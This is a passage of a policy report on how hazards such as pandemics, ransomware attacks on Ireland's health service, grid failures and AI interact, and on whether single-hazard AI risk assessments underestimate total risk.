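Without electricity, health workers cannot refrigerate vaccines and samples or run laboratory equipment and ventilators. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how unreliable power made Ebola harder to treat in West Africa, where the disease killed 11,310 people between 2014 and 2016. It cites a World Bank estimate that only 28 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. Because the grid there is always weak, it can worsen an epidemic even without a major blackout.

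The best-documented case in a rich country is the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE's board commissioned from the consultancy PwC, traces the attack to March of that year, when someone opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The attackers spent eight weeks inside the network. Two hospitals and the HSE's antivirus provider noticed suspicious activity, but the HSE did not start an investigation. On 14 May the attackers encrypted files across the network, and the HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the damage.

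HSE managers estimated that the attackers had encrypted 80 per cent of its systems. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that five radiotherapy centres stopped treatment and 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Inpatient activity at Ireland's children's hospitals fell by 40 per cent in May and 28 per cent in June, according to board minutes reported by Medical Independent (2021). The attackers released a decryption key after six days, although the HSE says it paid no ransom. The HSE still needed until 21 September to recover all its servers. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the cost to the HSE in 2021 at 51 million euros, excluding staff time and the costs of independently run hospitals.

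Efforts to control COVID-19 suffered less than hospital care. Vaccination continued, and The Journal (2021) reported that test results and contact tracing had resumed after about a day. The test referral system stayed down, so contacts of infected people went to walk-in centres. A public health doctor told Medical Independent that this made results harder to chase, because her team no longer knew when people had been tested.

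National disease surveillance took longest to recover. The HSE had shut down the central database of infectious diseases as a precaution, although the attackers had not broken into it, and many of the laboratories and health departments that supplied its data went back to paper. By the time they could enter new cases again, they had a backlog of about 75,000 COVID-19 cases, according to HPSC's *Reporting on epidemiology of COVID-19 from the national Computerised Infectious Disease Reporting* (2021), a notice from Ireland's disease surveillance centre. Staff had to enter the backlog while dealing with a new wave of infections, and normal reporting resumed only on 2 September.

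In the meantime, officials published provisional case counts. Weekly testing figures continued without a break, according to an official answer published by the Oireachtas (2021), Ireland's parliament. When validated records replaced the provisional ones, the national total fell by about 1,700, roughly 2 per cent of the cases diagnosed since the attack. For three and a half months, Ireland therefore had less reliable information about the epidemic but still knew roughly how many people were testing positive.

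The pandemic may also have made such an attack more likely. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, point out that remote working and online care increased health services' exposure to cyberattacks. It is harder to tell whether the attack and the pandemic did more harm together than they would have separately because, as the Comptroller and Auditor General notes, COVID-19 also caused many of the cancelled appointments, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

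Staff accounts suggest extra harm. Moore and colleagues held focus groups with 36 health workers, who felt the attack had put more stress on staff than the whole pandemic up to then. Some had worked 16-hour days and reconstructed radiotherapy doses from memory. The researchers recruited from the services the attack had hit hardest, so the strain elsewhere was probably lower.

Some ways of coping with the attack also conflicted with measures against the virus. Without email or shared files, staff held regular meetings in person, which they had been limiting because of the pandemic. Services that still used paper records were barely affected by the outage, but paper makes an epidemic harder to track. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on resilience to global catastrophes, finds the same conflict more generally. Good health data helps a country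 through a pandemic, while low reliance on digital technology helps it through a loss of infrastructure.

The HSE's emergency plans covered pandemics, bad weather, serious accidents and terrorism. All of these bring a sudden rush of patients, and the planners assumed that the infrastructure needed to treat them would still work. PwC found no contingency plan for a complete loss of computer systems. But it also found that managing COVID-19 had made the HSE better at handling crises, so in that respect the first emergency reduced the harm from the second.

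A cyberattack on one hospital may also affect others nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one American health provider to disruption at neighbouring emergency departments. In an epidemic, those departments might have no spare beds.

### When an epidemic keeps workers at home

Before COVID-19, forecasts suggested that many workers could be absent during a pandemic. *Pandemic influenza*, an article on occupational medicine, reports that the Public Health Agency of Canada expected 15 to 27 per cent of workers to be absent at the peak of an influenza pandemic. A British survey cited in *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* suggested that illness and childcare could reduce attendance among health workers by 45 per cent.

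The early figures from the United States were much lower. Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues (2020), in *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations*, used a monthly survey of about 54,000 households. They counted full-time workers as absent if they worked fewer than 35 hours in the survey week because of illness, injury or quarantine. In April 2020, 2.2 per cent of full-time workers were absent, close to the average for the previous five years. But absence rose sharply in some jobs that people could not do from home.

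| Occupation | Expected absence | Absence in April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare support | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Production, including meat processing | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Transport and moving goods | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The evidence of an increase is weaker for transport workers and healthcare practitioners than for the other groups. The figures cannot be compared directly with the forecasts, because some forecasts included people who stayed at home to look after children or out of fear. A national survey covering one week per month could easily miss a severe local outbreak.

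National averages are also a poor guide to small teams of specialists. Suppose a control room has six qualified operators and needs at least four. If each is absent 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the room is understaffed about once in 6,500 shifts. With 5 per cent absence this happens about once in 450 shifts, and with 25 per cent about once in six. The true risk would be higher because operators who share a room can infect one another, so their absences are not independent.

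Power companies reduced this risk by isolating their operators. Wormuth and colleagues describe how Slovenia's grid operator isolated a team of six at the national control centre for two weeks while their replacements quarantined at home. National Grid, which serves the north-eastern United States, housed 200 workers at a secret location, most of them in camper vans, and replaced them with another 200 at the end of the month. Canada had no major disruption to its power supply. Lockdowns also reduced demand for electricity, by about 25 per cent in Spain and 18 per cent in Italy. However, operators then had to cut generation and revise their forecasts.

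A major storm would have made the COVID-19 pandemic harder for utilities to manage. Many utilities give staff a second job during storms so that they can quickly assemble large repair crews, but in 2020 National Grid was reducing its contractors' travel to slow the spread of the virus. The lockdowns during the locust swarms created a similar conflict between limiting travel and responding to an emergency.

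### A worldwide loss of infrastructure

A much deadlier disease might keep so many people at home that the grid failed. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* describes a hypothetical case in which illness and fear leave power companies unable to repair storm damage, causing several small blackouts. Supply and demand fall out of balance, power stations shut down to prevent damage, and there are too few staff to restart them. Water, telephones and fuel production then fail, so replacement parts can no longer reach the grid. The chain is coherent, but the scenario provides no evidence of how likely each step is.

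*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how a global loss of electricity would affect harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. The researchers used data for small areas of farmland across the world to fit a statistical model that relates yields to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. In the model, each additional unit of fertiliser multiplies the expected yield by a fixed factor.

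They then removed the inputs that depend on industry. In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, and they cannot irrigate with powered pumps. From the second year, the fuel, artificial fertiliser and pesticides are gone, and farmers rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
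|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75 per cent of their production. Africa's average loss is only about 26 per cent, because many African farmers already use few industrial inputs.

The estimates could be too low. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues, so farmers still receive supplies and food still reaches people. They also leave out improved crop varieties because they lack data, and expect this to understate the losses. The model also relies on comparing places that use different amounts of each input today, which may not show what would happen if one farm suddenly lost those inputs. For example, it predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides.

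A pandemic is one of four causes they consider for such a collapse, along with solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. They think a pandemic would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19 to cause one. But they use the same calculation for all four causes, so it does not account for farm workers dying in a pandemic or for fewer people needing food.

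*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) makes the opposite simplification. To isolate the effects of losing food, it assumes that agriculture fails completely while infrastructure remains undamaged. Either assumption is reasonable for a first estimate, but adding the two results would not show what happens when a country loses its harvest, electricity and many of its workers at once.

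### What AI could change

The attackers in Ireland used fairly simple, well-known methods. PwC lists ways a more sophisticated attack could have done more harm, such as by destroying data on a large scale, spreading automatically to medical devices or encrypting the COVID-19 vaccination system. AI could put such methods within reach of less skilled groups. In tests, AI has carried out much of a cyberattack by itself, but the idea that this would make attacks on hospitals deadlier is still conjecture.

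Hospitals' dependence on shared software is well documented. When Ireland's HSE took its national imaging system offline, X-ray machines still worked, but staff could not see patients' earlier images or share new ones. If many hospitals and laboratories relied on a single AI service to read scans or identify pathogens, they could lose it in the same way, or all be misled by the same fault. Many Irish staff had never kept paper records and needed training from more experienced colleagues. Relearning to read scans without AI during an emergency would be much harder. These dangers are conjecture too, though they resemble what happened in the Irish outage.

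AI could also help health services detect outbreaks earlier. If infections double every three days, raising the alarm nine days sooner leaves an eighth as many infections to deal with. A program that looked for unusual patterns in laboratory reports might gain some of that time. But it would need a steady supply of data, which the attack in Ireland interrupted.

Similarly, AI might shorten the search for drugs and vaccines, but companies would still need staff and electricity to test, manufacture and distribute them. Faster detection and treatment are therefore least certain to help when infrastructure has also failed. Software robots did help Ireland recover by processing part of the backlog of 75,000 cases. Such robots usually follow fixed rules for routine data entry, so this is weak evidence for what AI could do.

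### Would essential services survive a deadlier disease?

Most essential services kept running during COVID-19, partly for reasons that would also apply to a deadlier disease. Many power companies had written or updated pandemic plans after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and practised them during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. They also now know they can isolate control-room staff for weeks at a time.

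Other reasons were particular to COVID-19. Groenewold and colleagues suggest that absence stayed low partly because the people most likely to develop symptoms were over 70 and mostly retired. In the swine flu pandemic, 80 per cent of the people who died were under 65. A disease with this age pattern and a high death rate would affect the workforce much more directly. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, illness disrupted the coal supply, and shipments of hard coal to New York City fell by about 17 per cent. Grids now use less coal, but they depend more on specialists whom companies cannot quickly replace, such as the workers who refuel nuclear reactors.

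Fear could keep more people at home than illness. Studies cited in *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees' willingness to report to work* indicated that 20 to 30 per cent of the working population would not leave home during an influenza pandemic. People may not act as they say they will in a survey, and employers could persuade some to come in by offering protective equipment or safe housing. Absenteeism is difficult to forecast even for a familiar disease. *Current Data Gaps in Modeling Essential Worker Absenteeism Due to COVID-19* (White, Schlegelmilch and colleagues, 2020) reports a lack of good data on how long workers take to return after a hospital stay and how many stay away because a relative is ill.

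Fear could also slow an epidemic, because people who stay at home infect fewer others. But in 2020 those who stayed at home usually had electricity, running water and a way to get food. If too few people came to work to maintain these services, many households would have to go out to find water and food, and the disease would spread faster.

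## How do current AI risk assessments treat interactions between hazards?

Ireland's health service planned for pandemics on the assumption that its computers would keep working. Many AI risk assessments similarly examine each hazard as if everything else were normal. Some mention that hazards can interact, and a few researchers have proposed ways to estimate the effect. None of the methods described here includes a numerical estimate for a real case that crosses domains.

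### What companies, governments and experts assess

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. According to Chin, these frameworks generally assess particular capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says there is agreement on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

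*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises early frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for overlooking interactions, both among a model's capabilities and between AI systems. The versions it cites date from 2023 and 2024, so the criticism may not hold for current ones. Overlooking interactions is dangerous because a model that falls just short of separate limits for biology and hacking will pass, even if a group could combine the two skills in one attack.

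The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin summarises it, names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code also lists features that help to select such risks, including "compounding or cascading" effects, so interactions can be a reason to take a risk seriously. But it defines risk modelling as tracing how "a systemic risk" might materialise, which leaves open whether a company should trace how one of the four leads to another.

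The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also touches on interactions between hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues cite its 2025 edition when they warn that AI could set off cascades across connected infrastructures. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma". According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. The dilemma is probably worse for interactions, since researchers need evidence about both hazards and the link between them.

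Experts' ratings of separate hazards also provide little information about the total risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars, within five years. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, they put 18 of the 24 risks above 10 per cent and the rest above 5 per cent. The average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent.

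These ratings don't show how far the 24 risks overlap. If the risks were independent, the ratings would imply at least an 89 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance could be little more than 20 per cent.

Some of the 24 categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers, another category, does harm largely by making unsafe releases more likely, so the same disaster could count under both competition and the type of harm the unsafe system caused. This overlap matters less for setting priorities, which was the survey's aim, than for estimating total risk.

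The experts also judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors for most of the risks. Several hazards could therefore strike the same institutions, but rating each risk separately cannot show how much worse the damage would be if they struck at once.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American intelligence and homeland-security agencies often describe risk with a short formula, which the Federation of American Scientists uses in its own analysis of AI:

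risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked each year, half of all attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs it 20 million pounds, its risk is 1 million pounds a year.

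The formula helps planners see where they can act. Vaccination made people far less vulnerable to polio without eliminating the virus. Hotlines between nuclear powers made a fatal misunderstanding less likely, and treaties that limit arsenals reduce the damage a war could do.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2008 that the three terms are not independent, partly because attackers adapt to defences. Suppose a water company has two control rooms, and an attack would succeed 50 per cent of the time at one and 10 per cent of the time at the other. With the same 10 per cent chance of an attack and the same cost, using the average vulnerability of 30 per cent gives a yearly risk of 600,000 pounds. But an attacker who knows which room is weaker will choose it, which raises the risk to 1 million pounds.

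If the company then cuts the weaker room's vulnerability to 2 per cent, the average falls to 6 per cent and the formula gives 120,000 pounds. The attacker will now choose the other room, so the true figure is 200,000 pounds.

The terms can also rise together, and the Federation expects AI to make them do so. Suppose that in half of all years the chance of an attack is 5 per cent, its chance of success is 20 per cent and the damage is 10 million pounds, and that in the other years all three are three times as high. Multiplying the three averages gives a risk of 800,000 pounds a year. The true average is 1.4 million pounds, because attacks are most likely in the same years that they are most likely to succeed and would do the most damage.

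The formula includes other hazards only if an analyst adds them. For example, a blackout can make a hospital more vulnerable to a cyberattack, but an analyst who estimates that vulnerability under normal conditions will miss the effect. The consequences are also hard to confine to one target. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread automatically and caused disruption far beyond its original target. The Federation therefore treats the formula as a rule of thumb, not a literal equation.

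### Tracing the path from AI to harm

Some researchers replace the three terms with a longer series of steps. Chin's six maps, for example, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event that releases it and the consequences, and draws a flowchart of one possible scenario. Chin also classifies the catastrophes in seven ways, including whether the harm is intended and whether the causes are linear or feed back on one another. Chin classifies both weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as linear.

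Chin's flowcharts are separate, but some could be joined. International conflict is one possible consequence of a cyberattack, and the path to geopolitical conflict starts from an unstable world in which any event could set off a war. Joined, these paths lead from an AI model that can hack to a war between states. Chin acknowledges that real risks interconnect and gives an example in which an AI race leads an authoritarian government to launch a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Chin doesn't draw a flowchart for this example or assign probabilities to any of the paths.

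Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to work out how faults could combine into an accident. Because nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid, the assessor works through a list of the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor imagines each item at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and looks for ways it could lead to harm. Assessors can trace these paths forwards from the AI or backwards from the harm.

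Assessors consider interactions only if they choose one of the more thorough versions. They then use a grid to consider pairs of items that are more dangerous together, such as knowledge of software flaws and access to a company's network. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known or imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to check one by one. Assessors can also use a list of ways harm spreads or grows. In one example, biased diagnoses spread as more health-care providers adopt similar models, and the harm grows as medical practice adapts to them.

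This procedure could reveal how one AI system links two hazards, but it is less likely to detect that a hospital and a waterworks are linked because their different AI systems run in the same data centre. Wisakanto and colleagues call for better ways to model failures that affect several AI systems together.

The difference between a common cause and a cascade is central to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which calls them "common-mode failure" and "propagation". It divides the path to an existential catastrophe into five stages: an initial failure, its spread, the failure to stop it, a catastrophe and the failure to recover. Each stage needs its own evidence. For instance, two services failing at the same time does not prove that one brought down the other.

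Prevention and recovery may also depend on each other, because the same institutions and infrastructure can support both. A government that has lost its communications may fail to contain a disaster and then struggle to repair the damage. An analyst who multiplied a small chance of failed prevention by a small chance of failed recovery could therefore greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

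### Putting numbers on scenarios

Wisakanto and colleagues estimate how likely a scenario is by multiplying conditional probabilities. Their simplest example uses the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Assessors can draw on existing tests. For example, a finding that testers got past a model's safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts would be partial evidence for one step.

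The assessor then places the scenario in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, which range from a chance of one in ten or more to less than one in a trillion. A table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members make their estimates separately and compare their reasoning where they disagree. If they still disagree, they keep the highest remaining estimate.

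Broad bands suit events that have never happened, but they make joint probabilities very uncertain. If an assessor knows the chance of each of two hazards only to within a factor of ten, the joint probability is uncertain by a factor of 100, even if the hazards are independent. In the earlier example of two hazards, ignoring the shared cause would understate the frequency of joint disasters by a factor of eleven, an error that could go unnoticed within such broad bands.

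*Dark Speculation* proposes a process in which one team writes a detailed scenario of an imagined catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is within a given period and how much it would cost. An agency then combines their answers with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the scenario and the new figures, and commissions the next scenario. The idea comes from an American government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks.

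The method should cover more kinds of disaster than a list based only on past events. Separating the writers from the underwriters also lets the underwriters reject frightening but implausible stories. But the underwriters would still have no record of similar events to check their estimates against, and *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that they too could be over-anxious.

### Combining the scenarios

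Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level in each part of their assessment and the highest overall. They do not add scenarios up, and they avoid averaging because it could hide a severe risk. But an AI system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same overall score as a system with twenty such scenarios. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of likelihood and severity, but not which of them could happen together.

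Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that Bayesian networks, diagrams that connect events through conditional probabilities, could link related scenarios. For example, a network could include a power cut that makes both a hospital failure and a water failure more likely, and assessors could use it to calculate how often the two failures would coincide. They would first have to estimate every conditional probability, and the researchers leave simpler ways of doing this to future work.

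*Dark Speculation* adds up expected losses from different kinds of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that this is valid even if the hazards depend on one another, provided that analysts count no loss twice and estimate each one taking the other hazards into account.

Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals happens in 2 per cent of years and an epidemic, independently, in 10 per cent. The attack kills 100 people, or 400 if it comes during an epidemic. An analyst who ignores epidemics would expect cyberattacks to cause 2 deaths a year, but the correct average is 2.6. Adding 2.6 to the expected deaths from epidemics gives the correct total, whereas adding 2 gives a total that is too low. The error comes from the estimate for cyberattacks, not from adding the two risks together.

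*Dark Speculation* also adds up the variances, which measure how widely losses vary around their average. This is correct only if the different kinds of catastrophe are uncorrelated. But even a correct variance could falsely reassure readers. In the earlier example, where each hazard causes one unit of damage and the losses add, the shared cause raises the variance by only about 10 per cent.

A scenario that crosses domains, such as an attack on the power grid that stops the trains, is also hard to classify with this method because its categories must not overlap. This problem doesn't arise in the worked examples because each describes a single terrorist attack.

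*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the most general approach, a formula in which the total loss depends on all the disturbances together, the links between them and society's response. The formula could represent a common cause, a cascade or a shortage of emergency crews. But it contains no numbers, so anyone using it would have to supply the joint probabilities and the loss for each combination of hazards. With 24 hazards that each either happen or do not, there are more than 16 million combinations.

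| Assessment or method | What it produces | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, 2023–2024 | Limits on particular capabilities | Overlooked, according to Wisakanto and colleagues |
| EU code of practice | Four systemic risks to assess | Mentioned |
| Saeri and colleagues | Separate ratings of 24 risks | Overlap mentioned |
| Chin | Six flowcharts | Mentioned, with one example |
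| Wisakanto and colleagues | A risk level for each scenario | Optional, with no joint total |
| *Dark Speculation* | Probabilities and losses, added together | Not calculated |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Stages of failure and a general formula | Defined but not calculated |

The three methods at the bottom of the table are still largely untested. When Wisakanto and colleagues published theirs, they had a trial version of their workbook with its first users and were still planning case studies. *Dark Speculation* proposes a process that nobody had yet run for AI, and its best argument is that the process is worth trying.

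### The case for assessing by domain

People have good practical reasons to assess one hazard at a time. The 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues form 276 pairs, more than one for each of the 272 experts, and 2,024 groups of three. Most of these combinations are probably unimportant, but finding out which ones matter would take time away from hazards already known to be serious.

Expertise is also organised by domain. Governments built separate institutions and treaties for nuclear and chemical weapons because each required its own technical knowledge and inspections. A virologist can judge whether a laboratory method would work, and a grid engineer can judge whether a substation would survive an attack. Few people can do both, and a committee with one of each may still have nobody who understands how the two hazards interact.

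A single hazard is also easier to test than a combination of hazards. Aviation standards can require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers can check an aircraft's parts for compliance. An AI company can measure how well a model writes malicious software and compare the result with a limit it set in advance, but it cannot stage an epidemic during a blackout to measure the joint risk. A limit on that risk would rest mostly on judgement, so a company could more easily argue that its model complied.

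Someone also has to be responsible for managing interactions between hazards. Saeri and colleagues point out that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is spread too thinly. If a regulator must keep the chance of a grid failure below a certain level, the regulator is clearly to blame if the chance rises above it. A duty to manage "interactions" could be shared so widely that no one is accountable for it.

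Reducing the risk from one hazard often reduces joint risks too. If better security halves the number of cyberattacks on hospitals and leaves everything else unchanged, it also halves the number that coincide with an epidemic. An organisation can do this without knowing how strongly cyberattacks and epidemics are linked.

These are good reasons to keep specialist teams, but not to let each team assume that everything outside its field will work. Pandemic planners could estimate deaths with and without a power supply, and a grid operator could estimate the length of a blackout with a quarter of its staff absent. Both questions are within the teams' expertise, and the answers would supply some of the conditional estimates that the general methods lack. These estimates would not reveal a common cause that neither team knew about, such as an AI service that both had bought through different suppliers.

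## Do single-hazard assessments underestimate the total risk?

Even if a virologist and a grid engineer each estimate their own hazard correctly, neither estimate shows how often an epidemic and a blackout will coincide. It is tempting to conclude that adding up such estimates gives too low a total. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Biological, nuclear, cyber and infrastructure hazards are linked, mostly in ways that make matters worse.
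2. On balance, AI strengthens these links.
3. Risk assessments leave the links out.
4. Nothing else in the assessments makes up for the omission.

The premise about AI is needed only to claim that AI has made the underestimate larger. If the other three premises are true, single-hazard assessments would underestimate the total risk even without AI. But "total risk" could mean the average yearly loss, the chance of at least one catastrophe or the chance of several at once, and a link between two hazards can affect these measures very differently.

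### When one hazard triggers another

Suppose hazards A and B each have a 1 per cent chance per year from their own causes, and A also triggers B one time in five. In a year when A happens, B is avoided only if A does not trigger it (80 per cent) and its own causes do not produce it (99 per cent). B's chance in such a year is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or 20.8 per cent, so both hazards happen in about 0.21 per cent of all years. The table compares this with the result of ignoring the trigger. Each hazard by itself causes one unit of damage.

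| | Ignoring the trigger | With the trigger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of B | 1.00% | 1.20% | 1.2 |
| Chance of both in one year | 0.01% | 0.21% | 21 |
| Chance of at least one | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.0 |
| Expected yearly loss if both together cost 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0220 | 1.1 |
| Expected yearly loss if both together cost 10 | 0.0208 | 0.0386 | 1.9 |

B becomes only a fifth more likely, which hardly matters to a planner whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. But both hazards now occur in the same year about once in 480 years instead of once in 10,000. The chance of at least one disaster stays the same, because A can trigger B only in a year that already has a disaster.

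The estimate for B may be right even if the analyst has never thought about A. Someone who counts all past blackouts includes those that storms or earthquakes triggered, and would arrive at 1.2 per cent. Adding a separate allowance for triggered blackouts would count them twice. But if the analyst multiplies 1 per cent by 1.2 per cent to find the chance of both, the result will be about 17 times too low.

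Past records of a hazard reflect only the triggers that existed at the time. If AI creates a new way for one hazard to set off another, risk estimates for the second hazard based on those records will be too low until enough new cases have happened.

### Do links usually make matters worse?

The refinery fire after the Kocaeli earthquake and the cyberattack on Ireland's health service during COVID-19 show that some links are real and harmful. Others, such as a path from a cyberattack to nuclear war, remain conjecture. A sceptic could add that people who look for dangerous links will find them and overlook hazards that tend not to occur together.

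*Multi-hazard dependencies can increase or decrease risk* (Hillier, Matthews and colleagues, 2020) examines weather delays on Britain's railways, which cost the rail operator about £65 million a year, mostly between October and March. To estimate what the worst winters would have cost if the hazards were unrelated, the researchers shuffled the years of the 2006 to 2018 losses separately for each hazard, 10,000 times. The largest actual combined losses from floods and wind were 28 per cent higher than in the shuffled data, and those from cold and snow were 8 per cent higher.

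The worst losses from all four hazards were about 1 per cent lower, whereas an analyst who knew about these two links but assumed that the pairs were independent of each other would expect them to be 17 per cent higher. Westerly winds bring Britain floods and gales, while cold and snow tend to come with winds from the north and east, so a winter with a lot of one kind of weather usually has less of the other. The percentages are rough because the record is short, but the physical explanation is convincing. Hillier and colleagues suspect that such cases are common but often go unnoticed, partly because few people collect data on damage systematically and because different hazards are hard to compare. They add that modellers have so far concentrated on links that make outcomes worse.

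The objection is fair, but it needs a mechanism in each case. Nobody has identified a reason why epidemics should be rare in years with many cyberattacks. The closest parallel is the shortage of skilled attackers, which keeps some attacks from coinciding. AI that runs attacks by itself would ease that shortage.

### Does AI strengthen the links on balance?

The wiki entry *existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, and a security factor as anything that makes one less likely. AI could be both. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of advances that allow more sophisticated cyberattacks but also improve the tools for stopping them. If AI also helped health services detect outbreaks and grid operators prevent blackouts, it would make several fields safer at once.

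A shared defence still links the hazards it protects against, because if it fails, people lose its protection against all of them at once. How much this matters depends on whether organisations have kept their old defences. Suppose an AI system cuts the yearly chance of each of two hazards from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but fails in one year out of ten. In a year when it fails, each hazard's chance returns to 1 per cent if organisations have kept their old defences, but rises to 5 per cent if they have let them lapse.

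| | Average chance of each hazard | Chance of both in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00% | 0.010% |
| With AI, old defences kept | 0.55% | 0.003% |
| With AI, old defences lost | 0.95% | 0.027% |

AI makes double disasters much rarer if the old defences stay in place, even though it links the two hazards slightly. Without those defences, double disasters become 2.7 times as frequent, although two specialists who each studied one hazard would both correctly find a small improvement.

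Nobody has measured which of these outcomes is more common. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect a gradual loss of trained staff, which would lead towards the bottom row. However, Kolt and colleagues point out that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks, so an operator can limit the damage by keeping a system isolated.

It is also hard to know how much AI contributes to these links. Hospitals depended on electricity long before they used AI, and Chin notes that advances in biotechnology, robotics, quantum computing and energy may amplify risks too. The forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* treats tension between powerful states as another influence on several existential risks. If such tension also makes governments adopt AI hastily, it may be partly responsible for some links that seem to be caused by AI.

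This premise has the weakest support of the four. It is most plausible where many organisations rely on the same AI service and have no other way to work. The link between biological and cyber misuse looks modest as long as AI helps one kind of attacker much more than the other.

### Do assessments leave the links out?

Most assessments of AI risk, from company frameworks to expert surveys, treat hazards separately and at most mention how they interact. According to the forum essay *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, existential risk researchers typically treat threats to humanity as nearly independent, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* estimates how much each one contributes. Kolt and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society, which they think largely ignores how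 unpredictably failures can cascade. This criticism applies less to the code of practice under the Act, which does mention cascades.

Neglect is only part of the explanation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Where data are lacking, analysts may have to rely on expert judgement, but researchers have barely studied how reliable it is for this purpose.

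Most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes, which makes it hard to use for setting limits or comparing policies. Much of the literature therefore can't be said to underestimate the total risk, because it gives no numerical estimate.

But even a qualitative assessment can lead to the wrong priorities. In the trigger example, A and B would rank as equally serious in a single-hazard assessment, because each has a 1 per cent chance and causes one unit of damage. If they cause 10 units when they occur together, eliminating A would prevent 0.0286 units of damage a year, 2.7 times the 0.0106 units prevented by eliminating B's own causes. The difference is mostly due to the double disasters that A would have set off.

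*Dark Speculation* has a formula for the cost of leaving a scenario out of a numerical estimate:

shortfall = (1 − π) × frequency × average loss

π is the chance that an analyst who does not deliberately imagine new scenarios would still notice this one. Suppose an attack that shuts down a power grid and the hospitals it serves would happen once in 200 years and cost £10 billion. If π is 30 per cent, the analyst's estimate will on average be £35 million a year too low. The formula compares the analyst's estimate with the estimate underwriters would give for the scenario, not with the true risk. If the underwriters overestimate how often such attacks happen, the true shortfall is smaller.

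### Could other errors cancel the omission?

Defenders of single-hazard assessments can argue that even if assessors ignore real links between hazards, the total isn't necessarily too low, because other errors could inflate it.

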